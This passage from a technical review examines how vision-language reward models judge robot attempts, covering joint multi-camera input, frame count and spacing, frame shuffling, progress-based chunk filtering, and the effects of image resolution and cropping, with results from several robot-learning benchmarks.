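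It is a little surprising that rays help less with two cameras, because two rays can do something that one cannot. If one camera's ray and another camera's ray both pass through the grapes, they cross where the grapes are. The developers built this into the way tokens draw on each other. For rays with directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ and moments *m*₁ and *m*₂, they use the quantity

*d*₁ · *m*₂ + *m*₁ · *d*₂

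which is zero when the two lines meet or run parallel. If it is not zero, the two tokens cannot show the same point.

For example, a camera at the origin looks along the *x*-axis, so its central ray has direction (1, 0, 0) and moment (0, 0, 0). A second camera at (1, -1, 0) looks along the *y*-axis, with direction (0, 1, 0) and moment (0, 0, 1). The quantity is 0, and the lines cross at (1, 0, 0). Raising the second camera by 10 cm changes its moment to (-0.1, 0, 1) and the quantity to -0.1, and the lines miss each other by 10 cm.

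A zero does not prove that both cameras show the same object, because the arm may block one of the lines. The formula is only a starting point, and training can move the model away from it.

The evidence that rays help with two cameras is weak. When the developers only added the rays to the image tokens, as in the single-camera version, the PickCube error was slightly higher than without rays (0.040 against 0.037). Using the rays only to steer attention gave an error of 0.035, and doing both gave 0.034. Tau was slightly better without rays, at 0.891 against 0.876 for the full model.

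Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and other steps in the ablation moved the error in both directions. On StackCube, the new mask first raised the error from 0.052 to 0.079, and the exception for a frame's own progress token then lowered it to 0.045. The developers computed confidence intervals for the comparison with late fusion, but these reflect the choice of test attempts, not variation between training runs. A difference of 0.003 could easily vanish with another random seed. The gap between 0.101 and 0.049 is much harder to explain by the choice of seed.

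Rays require calibrated cameras, so a laboratory that has not measured its cameras' positions could leave the rays out and, judging by the PickCube figures, keep most of the benefit of joint input.

### A fixed camera and a wrist camera together

On the three real cup tasks described in the previous section, a fine-tuned Robometer did almost equally well with the fixed camera and the wrist camera. Averaging its estimates from the two cameras barely changed the MAE, from 0.104 for the fixed camera alone to 0.103, and raised tau from 0.849 to 0.869. Joint input lowered the MAE to 0.081, about 21% below late fusion, and raised tau to 0.892. The improvement appeared on all three tasks:

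| Task | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, joint input |
|---|---|---|
| Cup to plate | 0.114 | 0.089 |
| Pick up cup | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| Stack cups | 0.105 | 0.083 |

On the recordings played backward, tau ranged across tasks from 0.32 to 0.53 for the original Robometer, from 0.85 to 0.89 for the fine-tuned model, and from 0.90 to 0.93 for the joint model.

The 21% gain is well below the 41% to 69% gains in simulation, perhaps partly because progress was defined differently. In the simulator, true progress depended on the positions of the objects, so a view that hid the cube left out information needed to judge it. On the real robot, true progress was elapsed time, which a model can often estimate from the arm's position in either view.

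The real recordings contain no failed attempts, so they also cannot show whether joint input helps a model notice a dropped cup, which is what most users want a second camera for. Two of the three tasks have only eight test demonstrations each. The developers did not repeat the breakdown into mask and rays on the real robot, where the wrist camera's rays change whenever the arm moves and might matter more.

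### Second cameras and failed attempts

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model on real recordings that include failures. The model, called the General Reward Model, estimates how far the robot advanced or fell back between two moments of an attempt. It receives images of the start and the goal together with the images from every available camera at both moments, for instance one front camera and two wrist cameras. It uses no special mask or rays to combine them.

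The researchers collected 60 recordings each of a robot stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. For each task, 20 attempts succeeded, 20 partly succeeded and 20 failed. A fixed rule turned the model's progress estimates into one of these three verdicts. To count as a success, for example, a recording needed a final estimate above 0.8 and an average estimate above 0.6 over its last third.

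| Task | Single view | Several views |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 50 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Folding | 50 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Clearing | 51 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| All | 83.9% | 92.8% |

The extra views cut the number of wrong verdicts from 29 to 13. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to blocked views, such as a hand that covers the block during stacking. That is plausible, but they did not sort the errors by whether the single camera's view was blocked. The result supports adding cameras, but it does not show whether joint input works better than late fusion, because they did not try averaging separate judgments.

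The gain was smaller for ordering frames. At the medium of three sampling densities, the larger version of the model averaged a VOC of 0.91 with a single view and 0.96 with several. The second average appears to leave out EgoDex, a dataset of human hands filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, on which the two versions scored the same. On the other six datasets, the averages are about 0.92 and 0.96. A model that scores above 0.9 from one camera has little room to improve on this measure.

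Some cameras were also hidden at random during training so that the model would keep working if a view was blocked or missing. This makes the model more useful on a real robot, but it carries the risk described in the first section, because the training target stays the same even when the only camera that showed the outcome is hidden.

Results for purpose-built failure detectors are more mixed. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared one view with several views joined into a single picture. Using several views raised one of their two detection scores from 0.69 to 0.74 and left the other at 0.82. Their own detector keeps the views as separate images, which they say preserves the spatial structure of each one. Joining views also leaves fewer pixels for each one if the combined picture stays the same size.

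In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small VLM to detect when a simulated robot's behavior did not match its instruction, and found no gain from a second viewpoint. The model's accuracy was 85% with one viewpoint and 82% with two. A second camera probably adds little for this kind of error, because almost any camera would show, for example, a robot opening a drawer when it was told to push a block.

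### Do general-purpose models reconcile several views?

The previous tests all used models trained on robot recordings. Many users instead give a general-purpose VLM several camera views and ask for a judgment.

The grapes example from the first section shows how this can go wrong. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B-it received a start and an end frame from each camera. It wrote in its reasoning that the "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws", although two of the cameras showed them on the table. A majority vote over separate judgments of the three views would have given the right answer, if the model had read those two views correctly. Voting won't always work, though, because in other attempts only one camera will show the failure.

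Navasardyan and colleagues found that in the errors they inspected, the model tended to treat doubtful evidence as success. After a failed attempt to stack objects, its reasoning concluded that there was no reason to believe the attempt had failed. A misleading view is more damaging for a model with this tendency, because one image that looks like success can be enough for it to judge the attempt successful.

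On FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy averages 0.81 on the five real sources with one view, 0.74 on the three with two views and 0.72 on the three with three views. The extra cameras may not be the cause of this decline. The three-view group includes a contact-heavy assembly dataset on which every model does badly, and laboratories may install more cameras where the outcome is hard to see.

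*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether twelve VLMs can combine two views of the same scene, using photographs of everyday places instead of robots. In one task, the model had to count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs, without counting any twice. If both photographs show the same four chairs, the model can get the answer from either one. If the left photograph shows chairs 1 to 3 and the right one shows chairs 2 to 4, the answer is still four, but the model has to work out which chairs appear in both.

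| Model | Both views show the same objects | Each view shows objects missing from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 18.5% |

All twelve models did worse when they had to combine the views. Suhas and colleagues also had four open models count the objects in each picture separately, then compared those counts with the model's answer for both pictures together. When each picture contained objects missing from the other, the joint answer often equaled the larger of the two separate counts. For LLaVA-OneVision-2, this happened in 62% of the questions, while the joint answer equaled the sum in 4.5%. So a model given both pictures can still answer as if it had judged each one separately and kept one of the results.

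In another task, closer to the grapes example, the researchers used an image generator to add an object to one of the two pictures. In half the cases, the object was in an area visible only in that picture, so the two views could still be of the same scene. In the other half, it was in an area visible in both, so its absence from the other picture was a contradiction. The models had to say whether the views were compatible. Their accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.7%, and guessing would give 50%. Two models answered "yes" every time.

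This check would have caught the error with the grapes. A model that labels one picture "held" and another "on the table" should detect that both cannot be true at the same moment. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the model family on which Robometer and RoboReward are built, scored 49.3% on the test. The test uses only still photographs with artificial contradictions, so it doesn't give an error rate for robot verdicts.

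The same models were much better at judging which of two objects was nearer to a third, and GPT-5.5 scored 92.7%. Their weakness seems to be matching objects between pictures rather than spatial judgment in general. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in recordings of real robots. It used 1,708 multiple-choice questions about scenes filmed by several cameras at once. GPT-5, the best model tested, answered 56.4% correctly, against 91.0% for people and about 20% for guessing. On questions about which object in one view matched an object in another, GPT-5 scored 29.0% and people scored 95.0%.

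Those models date from 2025 or earlier. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for robots, and claimed that it reasons better across several camera streams, including overhead and wrist cameras. Neither FailBench nor OneScene-Bench includes this model.

Adding more views does not reliably help either. Suhas and colleagues increased the number of pictures from two to six while keeping every object visible in all of them. The four models they tested counted better at first, but began to get worse before the sixth picture. With reasoning turned on, the three models they compared counted worse in eight of nine settings.

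When a general-purpose VLM is used without further training, asking it for a separate judgment from each camera has the advantage of revealing disagreement. If the model answers "success" from one camera and "failure" from two others, a program can send the recording to a person instead of averaging the answers. With joint input, the model gives only one answer, which hides any such conflict. None of these studies measured how many wrong verdicts this check would catch, and it would miss any error that the model makes from every camera.

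## How do the number and spacing of frames change the judgment?

A VLM that judges a recording usually sees only some of its frames. The count is the number of frames the model receives, and the gap is the time between consecutive frames. A model given few frames can miss a short event completely, but adding frames enlarges the input, neighboring images look nearly identical, and a coarse progress score often stays the same from one frame to the next. Published experiments give conflicting results on which problem is worse, and almost all of them changed the count and the gap together.

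### What a few frames miss

Suppose that in the first section's 20-second recording of a robot putting grapes into a box, the grapes slip and hang from one finger for a second before the gripper catches them again. With five evenly spaced frames, at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds, the chance that one of them shows the slip is about one in five. If an event is shorter than the gap between frames, this chance is roughly the event's length divided by the gap.

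| Frames from a 20-second recording | Gap | Chance that a frame shows a one-second event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 s | 20% |
| 8 (as in Robometer) | 2.9 s | 35% |
| 15 | 1.4 s | 70% |
| 32 | 0.65 s | 100% |

One frame of the slip may not be enough, because a still image of grapes hanging from a finger could also show an awkward but stable grasp. With 32 frames, the slip appears in two of them only about 55% of the time. It is certain to appear in two only if the frames are at most half a second apart, which takes 41 frames.

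The same number of frames is less likely to catch the slip in a longer recording. If the robot takes 60 seconds, 32 frames lie almost two seconds apart and catch the slip about half the time. If the software draws 15 frames at random instead of spacing them evenly, the chance of catching the slip in the 20-second recording falls from 70% to about 54%, because some frames land close together and leave long gaps elsewhere.

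How much a missed event matters depends on what the model is judging. If the grapes fall and stay on the table, the last frame is enough to judge success. A slip that the gripper corrects doesn't show in the last frame, so a model that misses it can still give the right success label. But its progress estimates for that moment will be wrong, and so will a preference label that should favor the steadier of two attempts.

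Frames from after the event can also matter more than extra frames during it. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, point out that it may not be clear whether a grasp is secure until the robot lifts the object. Ten images of the closing fingers may look the same whether or not the grasp holds, while one image from two seconds later shows whether it held. A model can use that later image when it scores old recordings, but not when it supplies a reward while the robot is still moving.

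### Why close frames can produce a reward of zero

Many methods turn progress estimates into a reward by subtracting each estimate from the next, so the robot gets a positive reward only when the estimate rises. This works badly if the estimate has fewer possible levels than there are frames.

Suppose a model rates progress from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and it receives 32 frames of an attempt that goes smoothly from start to finish. The frames form 31 neighboring pairs, but the score can rise by one level only ten times. The other 21 pairs, about two thirds, have equal scores and a reward of zero. With five frames, the same model would have no equal pairs, since true progress would rise by 25 points from each frame to the next.

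The rewards still add up to 100 over the whole attempt, but they arrive in ten lumps, and the actions in between get no reward even though the robot was advancing throughout. A small setback, such as the grapes sliding back a few centimeters, may not show up.

Hu and colleagues measured how this kind of problem affects a robot's training data. They collected 4,096 attempts at LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks in which the robot handles several objects in turn. The attempts averaged 390 frames, and 46% failed. Various models estimated progress at every frame, and the researchers used these estimates to choose which parts of the recordings a policy should imitate.

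They made the choice in chunks. A chunk is a run of ten consecutive actions, the length that the policy learns to output at once. Its score is the estimated progress at the end of the ten actions minus the estimated progress at the start:

score of the chunk starting at frame *t* = *p*(*t* + 10) - *p*(*t*)

If the score was above zero, the chunk went into the training data. Otherwise they dropped it.

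With the 11-level model from the example, the filter would discard most of a perfect demonstration. A smooth attempt of 390 frames has 380 possible starting points for a chunk, and the score jumps ten times. Each jump falls inside ten of the overlapping chunks, so about 100 of the 380, or 26%, get a positive score, and the filter would discard the other 74%.

The table shows results for some of the real models. The last column is the share of tasks the policy completed after training on the selected chunks.

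| Source of the progress estimates | Chunks kept | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| None (all chunks kept) | 100% | 44.2% |
| LRM | 13.7% | 38.6% |
| R²VLM | 13.6% | 41.5% |
| Robometer | 89.5% | 46.8% |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.9% | 47.6% |
| ARS | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Simulator's record of the scene | 57.2% | 66.5% |

Filtering with either LRM or R²VLM, two models trained to estimate progress, gave a worse policy than no filtering. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models rounding their estimates to a limited set of values or repeating them from frame to frame, which leaves many differences at exactly zero. Scoring with the simulator's own record, the closest measure of the truth in this experiment, gave positive scores to more than four times as many chunks.

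Keeping only a small share of the chunks does not by itself harm the policy. Keeping every chunk from the successful attempts and none from the failed ones retained 38.5% of the data and raised policy success to 52.6%. TOPReward and ARS kept nearly the same share, but their policies' success rates differed by 10.3 points. Which chunks are kept therefore matters a lot, and when the scores contain a run of zeros, that depends on where the score happens to jump.

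A finer scale removes the zeros, but small errors can still pass the filter. If a robot stands still and the model's estimate fluctuates by a fraction of a percent, about half of the differences will be positive, and the filter will keep them. For a later test on a real robot, Hu and colleagues used a stricter rule. They divided the progress scale into eight ranges and kept only the top 30% of chunks in each, so a tiny rise was no longer enough. Comparing frames that are further apart also helps, because the true change is then larger than the fluctuation, but it becomes harder to tell which action deserves the credit.

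### Ordering the frames at three densities

Tan and colleagues, whose reward model became more accurate with extra cameras, also tested it at three sampling densities. The sparse setting used only keyframes, which people had marked at the boundaries between task steps. The medium setting added evenly spaced frames between the keyframes, and the dense setting spread frames evenly over the entire recording. The researchers measured VOC, the rank correlation with the true frame order. The table gives averages over seven datasets of robots and human hands, but the last row appears to leave out the human dataset.

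| Model | Sparse | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| VLAC-2B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Tan and colleagues' 8B model, one camera | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Tan and colleagues' 8B model, several cameras | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Between sparse and dense sampling, GVL's score fell on five of the seven datasets, while the score of VLAC, an earlier reward model, rose on five. On the simulated RoboCasa kitchens, VLAC went from 0.00 to 0.32. Tan and colleagues write that the models they compared against tend to get worse as sampling becomes denser, which fits GVL but not VLAC. Both models order frames so poorly at every density that these changes may be weak evidence about the effect of sampling.

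The new model's own decline is small, and part of it probably comes from the measure. Suppose a model's estimates of progress have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, no matter how many frames it receives. The expected rank correlation with the true order is about 0.90 with five evenly spaced frames and about 0.84 with 32, because the easy frames at the start and the end make up a larger share of the smaller set. A drop of 0.02 or 0.03 therefore doesn't show that dense sampling made the model's estimates less accurate.

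Dense sampling can do real damage to a model that adds up small changes. Tan and colleagues' model estimates the progress between two moments as a share of the distance still to go. If a robot stands still and the model wrongly reports an advance of 1% at each comparison, the error accumulates:

estimated progress after *n* comparisons = 1 - 0.99ⁿ

After four comparisons, the robot is credited with 4% progress it did not make, and after 31, with 27%. To limit this drift, the researchers average the running total with two other estimates, one comparing the current frame directly with the start and the other comparing it with the goal. Neither depends on the number of frames in between. On three real tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the running total alone. Of the three estimates, the running total still worked best alone, so small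 steps evidently carry useful information too.

### Why Generative Value Learning shuffles the frames

A model that receives the frames of a successful demonstration in order can get a perfect VOC just by giving each frame a higher score than the last. Generative Value Learning (GVL), from 2024, prevents this by shuffling the frames.

A model might receive five evenly spaced frames, A to E in order of time, shuffled as B, E, C, A, D. If it answers 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 by position, its estimates for A to E are 75, 0, 50, 100 and 25, which give a VOC of exactly 0. Other shuffles give values above or below 0, but a model that answers from position alone has an average VOC of 0. The prompt includes the first frame of the attempt, labeled as 0% complete, so the model can compare the other frames with it.

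Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) say in *OpenGVL* that frames are shuffled because VLMs tend to imitate patterns in their input. They first ran several commercial models on unshuffled frames, found that the models relied too much on the order, and used shuffled frames for everything else. They did not publish the unshuffled scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

One benchmark gives each model only 15 random frames per episode because some models could not handle a longer input. On four sets of robot recordings, without worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.33 and 0.92. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored between -0.02 and 0.00, about what a model would get by counting upward. Qwen might have scored much better if it had seen the same frames in their original order. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

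Shuffling also removes the direction of movement, which is sometimes the best evidence that the robot is making progress, and it makes the task harder in a way unrelated to robots. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, a shuffled prompt in the style of GVL, its VOC on short pick-and-place recordings was 0.64. The same model reached 0.995 in the ARS workflow, which keeps frames in order. The counting trick could explain part of that difference, since progress always rises in these expert demonstrations.

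To check whether a model was only counting upward, they paired each recording with a wrong instruction. Each of the 500 simulated scenes contained two objects, and the wrong instruction named the one the robot did not touch. A model that only counts upward would report progress under both instructions. ARS's final estimate under the right instruction was on average 0.90 higher than its highest estimate under the wrong one. With the shuffled prompt, the difference was 0.35.

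Robometer ordered frames well, with a VOC of 0.98, but it did much worse on this test. With the wrong instruction, its estimates rose during 76% of the recording. Its training on mismatched instructions evidently did not fully carry over to these scenes. The model may have based its estimates on elapsed time, or it may have failed to tell the two objects apart.

### Five frames, one frame or the whole recording

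Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how frame count affects success labels, in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to a VLM until the VLM's success labels fit a few demonstrations. Before that step, they compared several versions of a basic success detector to choose one.

The standard version used Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training. The model received the instruction and five evenly spaced frames, and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure. One alternative gave it every frame of the recording, and another gave it only the last frame. The researchers trained a policy on each version's labels, with one reward at the end of each attempt, and measured how often the policy succeeded. They did not compare the labels themselves. They used two simulated tasks from Meta-World, closing a box and pushing a mug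 under a coffee machine, with five training runs per version.

The policies trained on labels from five frames did best on both tasks, ahead of those trained on labels from the full recording or from the last frame alone. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

To explain the result with the full recording, Gumbsch and colleagues hypothesize that a longer input makes the task more complex for the model, and that a few informative frames with a one-character answer make the model more reliable. An attempt in these tasks can last 100 steps, so the full recording has up to 20 times as many images as the five-frame input. Five frames and a short answer also made the detector about ten times faster than the earlier version they had adapted.

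The result for the last frame is harder to explain, because both tasks depend on where the objects end up. The other four frames may help the model tell the objects apart or identify what the robot moved. If so, a success detector needs at least some earlier frames even when success depends only on the final state.

There are other reasons not to read this as a general rule in favor of few frames:

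- The comparison covers one model. The researchers also tried the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, which did no better with five frames, but they did not report the larger model with the full recording.
- A policy's success depends on the kind of labeling error as well as the number of errors. A policy can learn to exploit false successes, so a detector with more correct labels overall could still produce a worse policy.
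- They ran the comparison with the original, generic instructions. Several of the rewritten instructions tell the model to look only at the final frame and ignore what came before, which might change how many frames it needs.

Gumbsch and colleagues also shortened the input of their GVL baseline to ten frames of a demonstration and five of the attempt, and its accuracy on recorded data rose. But they removed the written descriptions from its output at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement. They gave RoboReward the full recording because Lee and colleagues had trained it that way. RoboReward produced no useful policy on these tasks, which Gumbsch and colleagues suspect has more to do with its training on real robots than with its input.

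The RoboReward choice suggests that a rule about frame count may not carry over from one model to another. A fine-tuned model has learned from recordings sampled in a certain way, and five frames may differ from its training data as much as a new camera angle would. A result from an untuned Qwen model therefore doesn't show which sampling is best for a model trained on full recordings or, like Robometer, on eight frames.

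### When more frames help

*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested frame count in a system where most images never reach the VLM. At the start of an attempt, the VLM splits the task into subgoals, such as "the red cube is in the red bowl", and identifies which are already complete. It also writes short programs that list where an object could be if a subgoal is met and where it could be if not. Another model, SAM 2, then tracks the objects from image to image, and a statistical method called a particle filter updates the status of the subgoals.

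The filter keeps 100 guesses, called particles. For one subgoal, a particle is a number *h* between 0 (not complete) and 1 (complete). With each new image, the filter weights every particle by

weight = *h* · *d*₀ + (1 - *h*) · *d*₁

where *d*₀ is the distance from the object to the nearest "not complete" position and *d*₁ the distance to the nearest "complete" one. If the cube lies in the bowl, *d*₁ might be 1 cm and *d*₀ 20 cm. A particle with *h* = 0.9 then gets a weight of 18.1, and one with *h* = 0.1 gets 2.9. The filter copies particles in proportion to their weights, so most of the survivors have a high *h*.

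Each particle can move only a little between images, so the filter needs several images to correct a wrong first answer from the VLM. This is probably why Zhao and colleagues warn that too few images can lower accuracy. They varied the number of images used to compute each reward on one task, sorting cubes into bowls of matching color, and chose 25 as a good balance between accuracy and computing time.

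The system judged 94.6% of subgoals correctly on that task with its default VLM, Qwen2-VL-72B from 2024. When the same VLM instead judged the subgoals at every step from the current image, its accuracy was 68.8%. The two setups differ in much more than the number of frames, but the comparison shows that a long series of images can be useful if something other than the VLM's context keeps track of it. The test of frame count itself covers a single simulated task and is little evidence of how many images a VLM can handle at once.

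Hu and colleagues found that a model given a complete long recording often describes it coarsely or wrongly. It misses short changes or confuses a failed attempt with a later successful one. Their method, ARS, therefore lets the model retrieve more images while it works. The model can pick a stretch of the recording, choose how densely to sample it, and crop the images. If the model labels a stretch as the robot grasping a pot, the software checks that the model has received images from inside that stretch and from just before and after it.

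On the long LIBERO tasks, adding this targeted inspection to a simpler version of ARS raised policy success from 45.4% to 52.3%. It also increased the model's input from about 243,000 to 413,000 tokens per recording. Some of the gain in success may come from cropping rather than from extra frames. Having the model then verify the list of events in a fresh context raised success to 57.9%. On the short pick-and-place recordings, which average about 32 frames, targeted inspection added little.

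The results of Gumbsch and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues suggest that whether five frames are enough depends on the length of the task. In a 100-step attempt to push one mug, five frames are about 25 steps apart and probably show everything important. In a 390-step attempt with several objects, they are almost 100 steps apart, and the robot could pick up an object, drop it and pick it up again between two frames. Nobody has run the five-frame detector on the long tasks, so this is an inference from two different systems.

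### Telling count and spacing apart

When software samples a recording evenly from start to end, the count and the gap are tied together:

length of the recording = (count - 1) × gap

Sampling 32 frames instead of 5 from the same recording also shortens the gap between frames, so an experiment that changes only the count cannot show whether a change in the verdict comes from a longer input or from closer frames. In Gumbsch and colleagues' comparison, the full recording has both more frames and closer frames than the five-frame input. Tan and colleagues' densities also differ in which moments they show, because keyframes mark where one step ends and the next begins. Those moments are likely to look more different from one another than evenly spaced frames do, which alone should make them easier to order.

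To test whether the length of the input alone affects the verdicts, a researcher could add 27 plain gray images to the five frames from the 20-second grape recording. The model would then receive 32 images but no new information about the robot. If its verdicts got worse, length would be a likely cause. The gray images might confuse the model for some other reason, so a second test with repeated frames in their place would be a useful check.

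To test the effect of spacing, a researcher could keep the number of frames at eight and vary how much of the recording they cover. The frames are 2.9 seconds apart if they cover the full 20 seconds and 0.7 seconds apart if they cover only the last five. The shorter window omits the first 15 seconds, so it suits only tasks where the decisive event comes at the end or where someone has already marked when it happens.

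Without such tests, the gap between frames is easier to choose than the number of frames, because it follows from the task. If the shortest event that should change the verdict lasts a second, a gap of half a second guarantees two images of it. Too few comparisons have been published to predict whether a given model can still judge reliably with the resulting number of frames.

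## Do image resolution and cropping change the verdict?

Cropping changes many verdicts and, on average, improves them a little. In the largest test on robot recordings, part of FailBench, cropping changed about 18% of Gemini 3 Flash's success labels, correcting 223 and introducing 160 errors. The effect of resolution alone is much less clear because experiments on robots have rarely isolated it. However, whether an image is too small to answer the question can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

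### Pixels, tokens and a 3 mm gap

The camera in the earlier projection example takes in about 1.15 m of the table. If the image is 256 pixels wide, each pixel covers 4.5 mm. One of Robometer's image tokens, 32 pixels a side, covers about 14 cm.

Suppose the robot has to push a peg into a hole and stops 3 mm short. Seen from the side at 4.5 mm per pixel, the gap is about 0.67 pixels wide. A pixel records the average light from the area it covers, so a black gap in a white part would make one pixel about two thirds darker. A soft shadow 4.5 mm wide could produce the same pixel.

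If the camera recorded the scene at a width of 1,280 pixels, each pixel covers 0.9 mm.

| Detail | Width in a 256-pixel image | Width in the 1,280-pixel original |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, 4 cm | 8.9 pixels | 44 pixels |
| Space between finger and object, 1 cm | 2.2 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Peg not fully inserted, 3 mm | 0.67 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| Peg not fully inserted, 1 mm | 0.2 pixels | 1.1 pixels |

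A 256 by 256 pixel crop from the original image keeps the gap at 3.3 pixels. It uses 64 tokens, the same number as the whole scene shrunk to that size, but shows only 23 cm of the table, so each token covers 2.9 cm instead of 14 cm.

Cropping and enlarging an image helps only if somebody kept the high-resolution original. If a dataset stores images 256 pixels wide, software can enlarge the area around the peg, but it calculates the new pixels from the old ones, so the gap stays as ambiguous as before. In *RoboTeam* (2026), AI agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol controlled robot arms using images of only 128 by 80 pixels. One agent wrote in its notes that such images don't directly resolve how deep a blade sits, and another wrote that enlarging an image adds no resolution.

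### Why enlarging an image can still help

Enlarging an image changes how the model encodes the scene, though it adds no new information. In the small image, the 4 cm cube covers about 8% of a token's area, and the same token also has to encode the table around the cube. Enlarging the image four times per side makes the cube 35 pixels wide, slightly wider than a token.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, measured how much this matters for three open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They used questions about small objects and text in ordinary photographs, with no robots. Each model first answered from a shrunken image. The researchers then added a close-up of the relevant area, taken from the original photograph, and collected the questions that this close-up turned from wrong to right. For those questions, they tried cheaper changes:

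- reusing the tokens the model had already computed for that area
- covering the background, or cropping to the area without enlarging it
- enlarging the pixels the model had already received

They also applied each change to a random area of the same size, because any change to the input will flip some answers by chance.

When images were shrunk to a seventeenth of their pixels, or about a quarter of their width and height, enlarging the relevant area without adding detail corrected 47% to 73% of these errors, depending on the model and question set. Enlarging a random area corrected 1% to 3%. So in many cases the evidence was in the small image, but too small for the model to use. Most of the benefit appeared only when pictures of objects were enlarged 6 to 12 times per side. For the cube, that would mean a width of roughly 50 to 110 pixels.

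Ge and colleagues assigned each error to the simplest change that fixed it. They found that 23% to 50% of errors at this level of shrinking required a close-up with the original pixels. When images kept a quarter of their pixels, the range fell to 12% to 23%. The 3 mm gap belongs with the errors that needed the close-up, but the cube may not.

These percentages describe only errors that a good close-up could fix, so they are not gains in overall accuracy. The close-up also turned some right answers wrong. The researchers gave the models the correct location of the relevant area. When the models had to find it themselves in the most heavily shrunken images, their boxes covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions. A model judging a robot has the same problem, because somebody or something must decide where to crop.

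### Few tests of resolution on robots

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given a VLM the same robot attempts at several resolutions and compared its success labels or progress estimates. The closest experiment is about choosing actions.

In *EVE*, Ali, Patlin and colleagues (2025) let a VLM correct a robot's movements whenever its planned actions became inconsistent. The VLM either picked the best of several paths drawn over the camera image, a choice similar to a preference label, or named a corrective movement. In a simulated task where a mobile robot puts an object in its place, the robot benefited more from the VLM's help with 512-pixel images than with 256-pixel ones. The simulator rendered each size separately, so the larger images contained real additional detail.

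The size of the improvement appears only in a chart. In the main experiments, which used 512-pixel images, the VLM's help raised success on this task from 56.9% to 58.6%. That gain is about as large as the random error in a success rate measured over 1,008 attempts, so the comparison of resolutions is based on a small and uncertain gain.

Other experiments varied the image size for VLMs doing other tasks. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, as agents in simulated environments, with images 300, 500 and 700 pixels wide. On manipulation and navigation, they did best at 500. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compared VLMs' answers to questions about images of 224 by 224 and 560 by 480 pixels. The scores changed slightly, mainly in fine-grained categories such as the state of an object, a detail that success labels often depend on. These experiments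 don't measure how many verdicts about robots would change, but they are a reason not to assume that larger images always help.

Small images can be enough when the outcome is easy to see, such as whether a ring surrounds a peg or lies beside it. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open VLM to label robot attempts from ten frames about 288 pixels high, plus final frames from other cameras. On two tasks it had not trained on, unclipping a cable and placing a ring over a wooden peg, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 92.5% over 80 attempts.

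### Finding the decisive area and cropping to it

FailBench's cropping method deals with the problem of where to look by using one VLM to choose an area and a second, or the same one again, to judge it. Navasardyan and colleagues call these the localizer and the detector. For the recording of a robot putting grapes into a box, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The localizer receives four frames spread over the recording and the instruction. It does not receive the outcome.
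2. It returns one rectangle around the part of the image that should settle whether the attempt worked, such as the box and the grapes.
3. Software cuts the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle. Images from wrist cameras and other moving cameras stay whole, because a fixed rectangle would show a different part of the scene in each frame.
4. The detector judges the attempt from the cropped images, with the same prompt, number of frames and settings as before.

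With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. If cropping had no effect, so that a changed verdict was equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 223 to 160 would occur about 15 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0015).

The table shows some of the sources.

| Source | Full frame | Cropped | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, simulated robot | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
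| RoboArena, real robots in several laboratories | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
| Robometer's real test recordings | 0.850 | 0.900 | 11 | 5 |
| RH20T, robots steered by people | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| Robometer's simulated recordings | 0.857 | 0.837 | 25 | 31 |
| BridgeData V2, with edited failures | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL, moving items between bins | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |

Cropping improved the verdicts on ten of the thirteen sources and made them worse on three. SimplerEnv accounts for 32 of the net gain of 63 correct verdicts. Excluding SimplerEnv, cropping fixed 165 verdicts and broke 134, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The average gain on the other twelve sources is about 1.7 points. Cropping probably helps Gemini 3 Flash, but the effect on other kinds of recordings will probably be smaller than SimplerEnv's 10.7 points.

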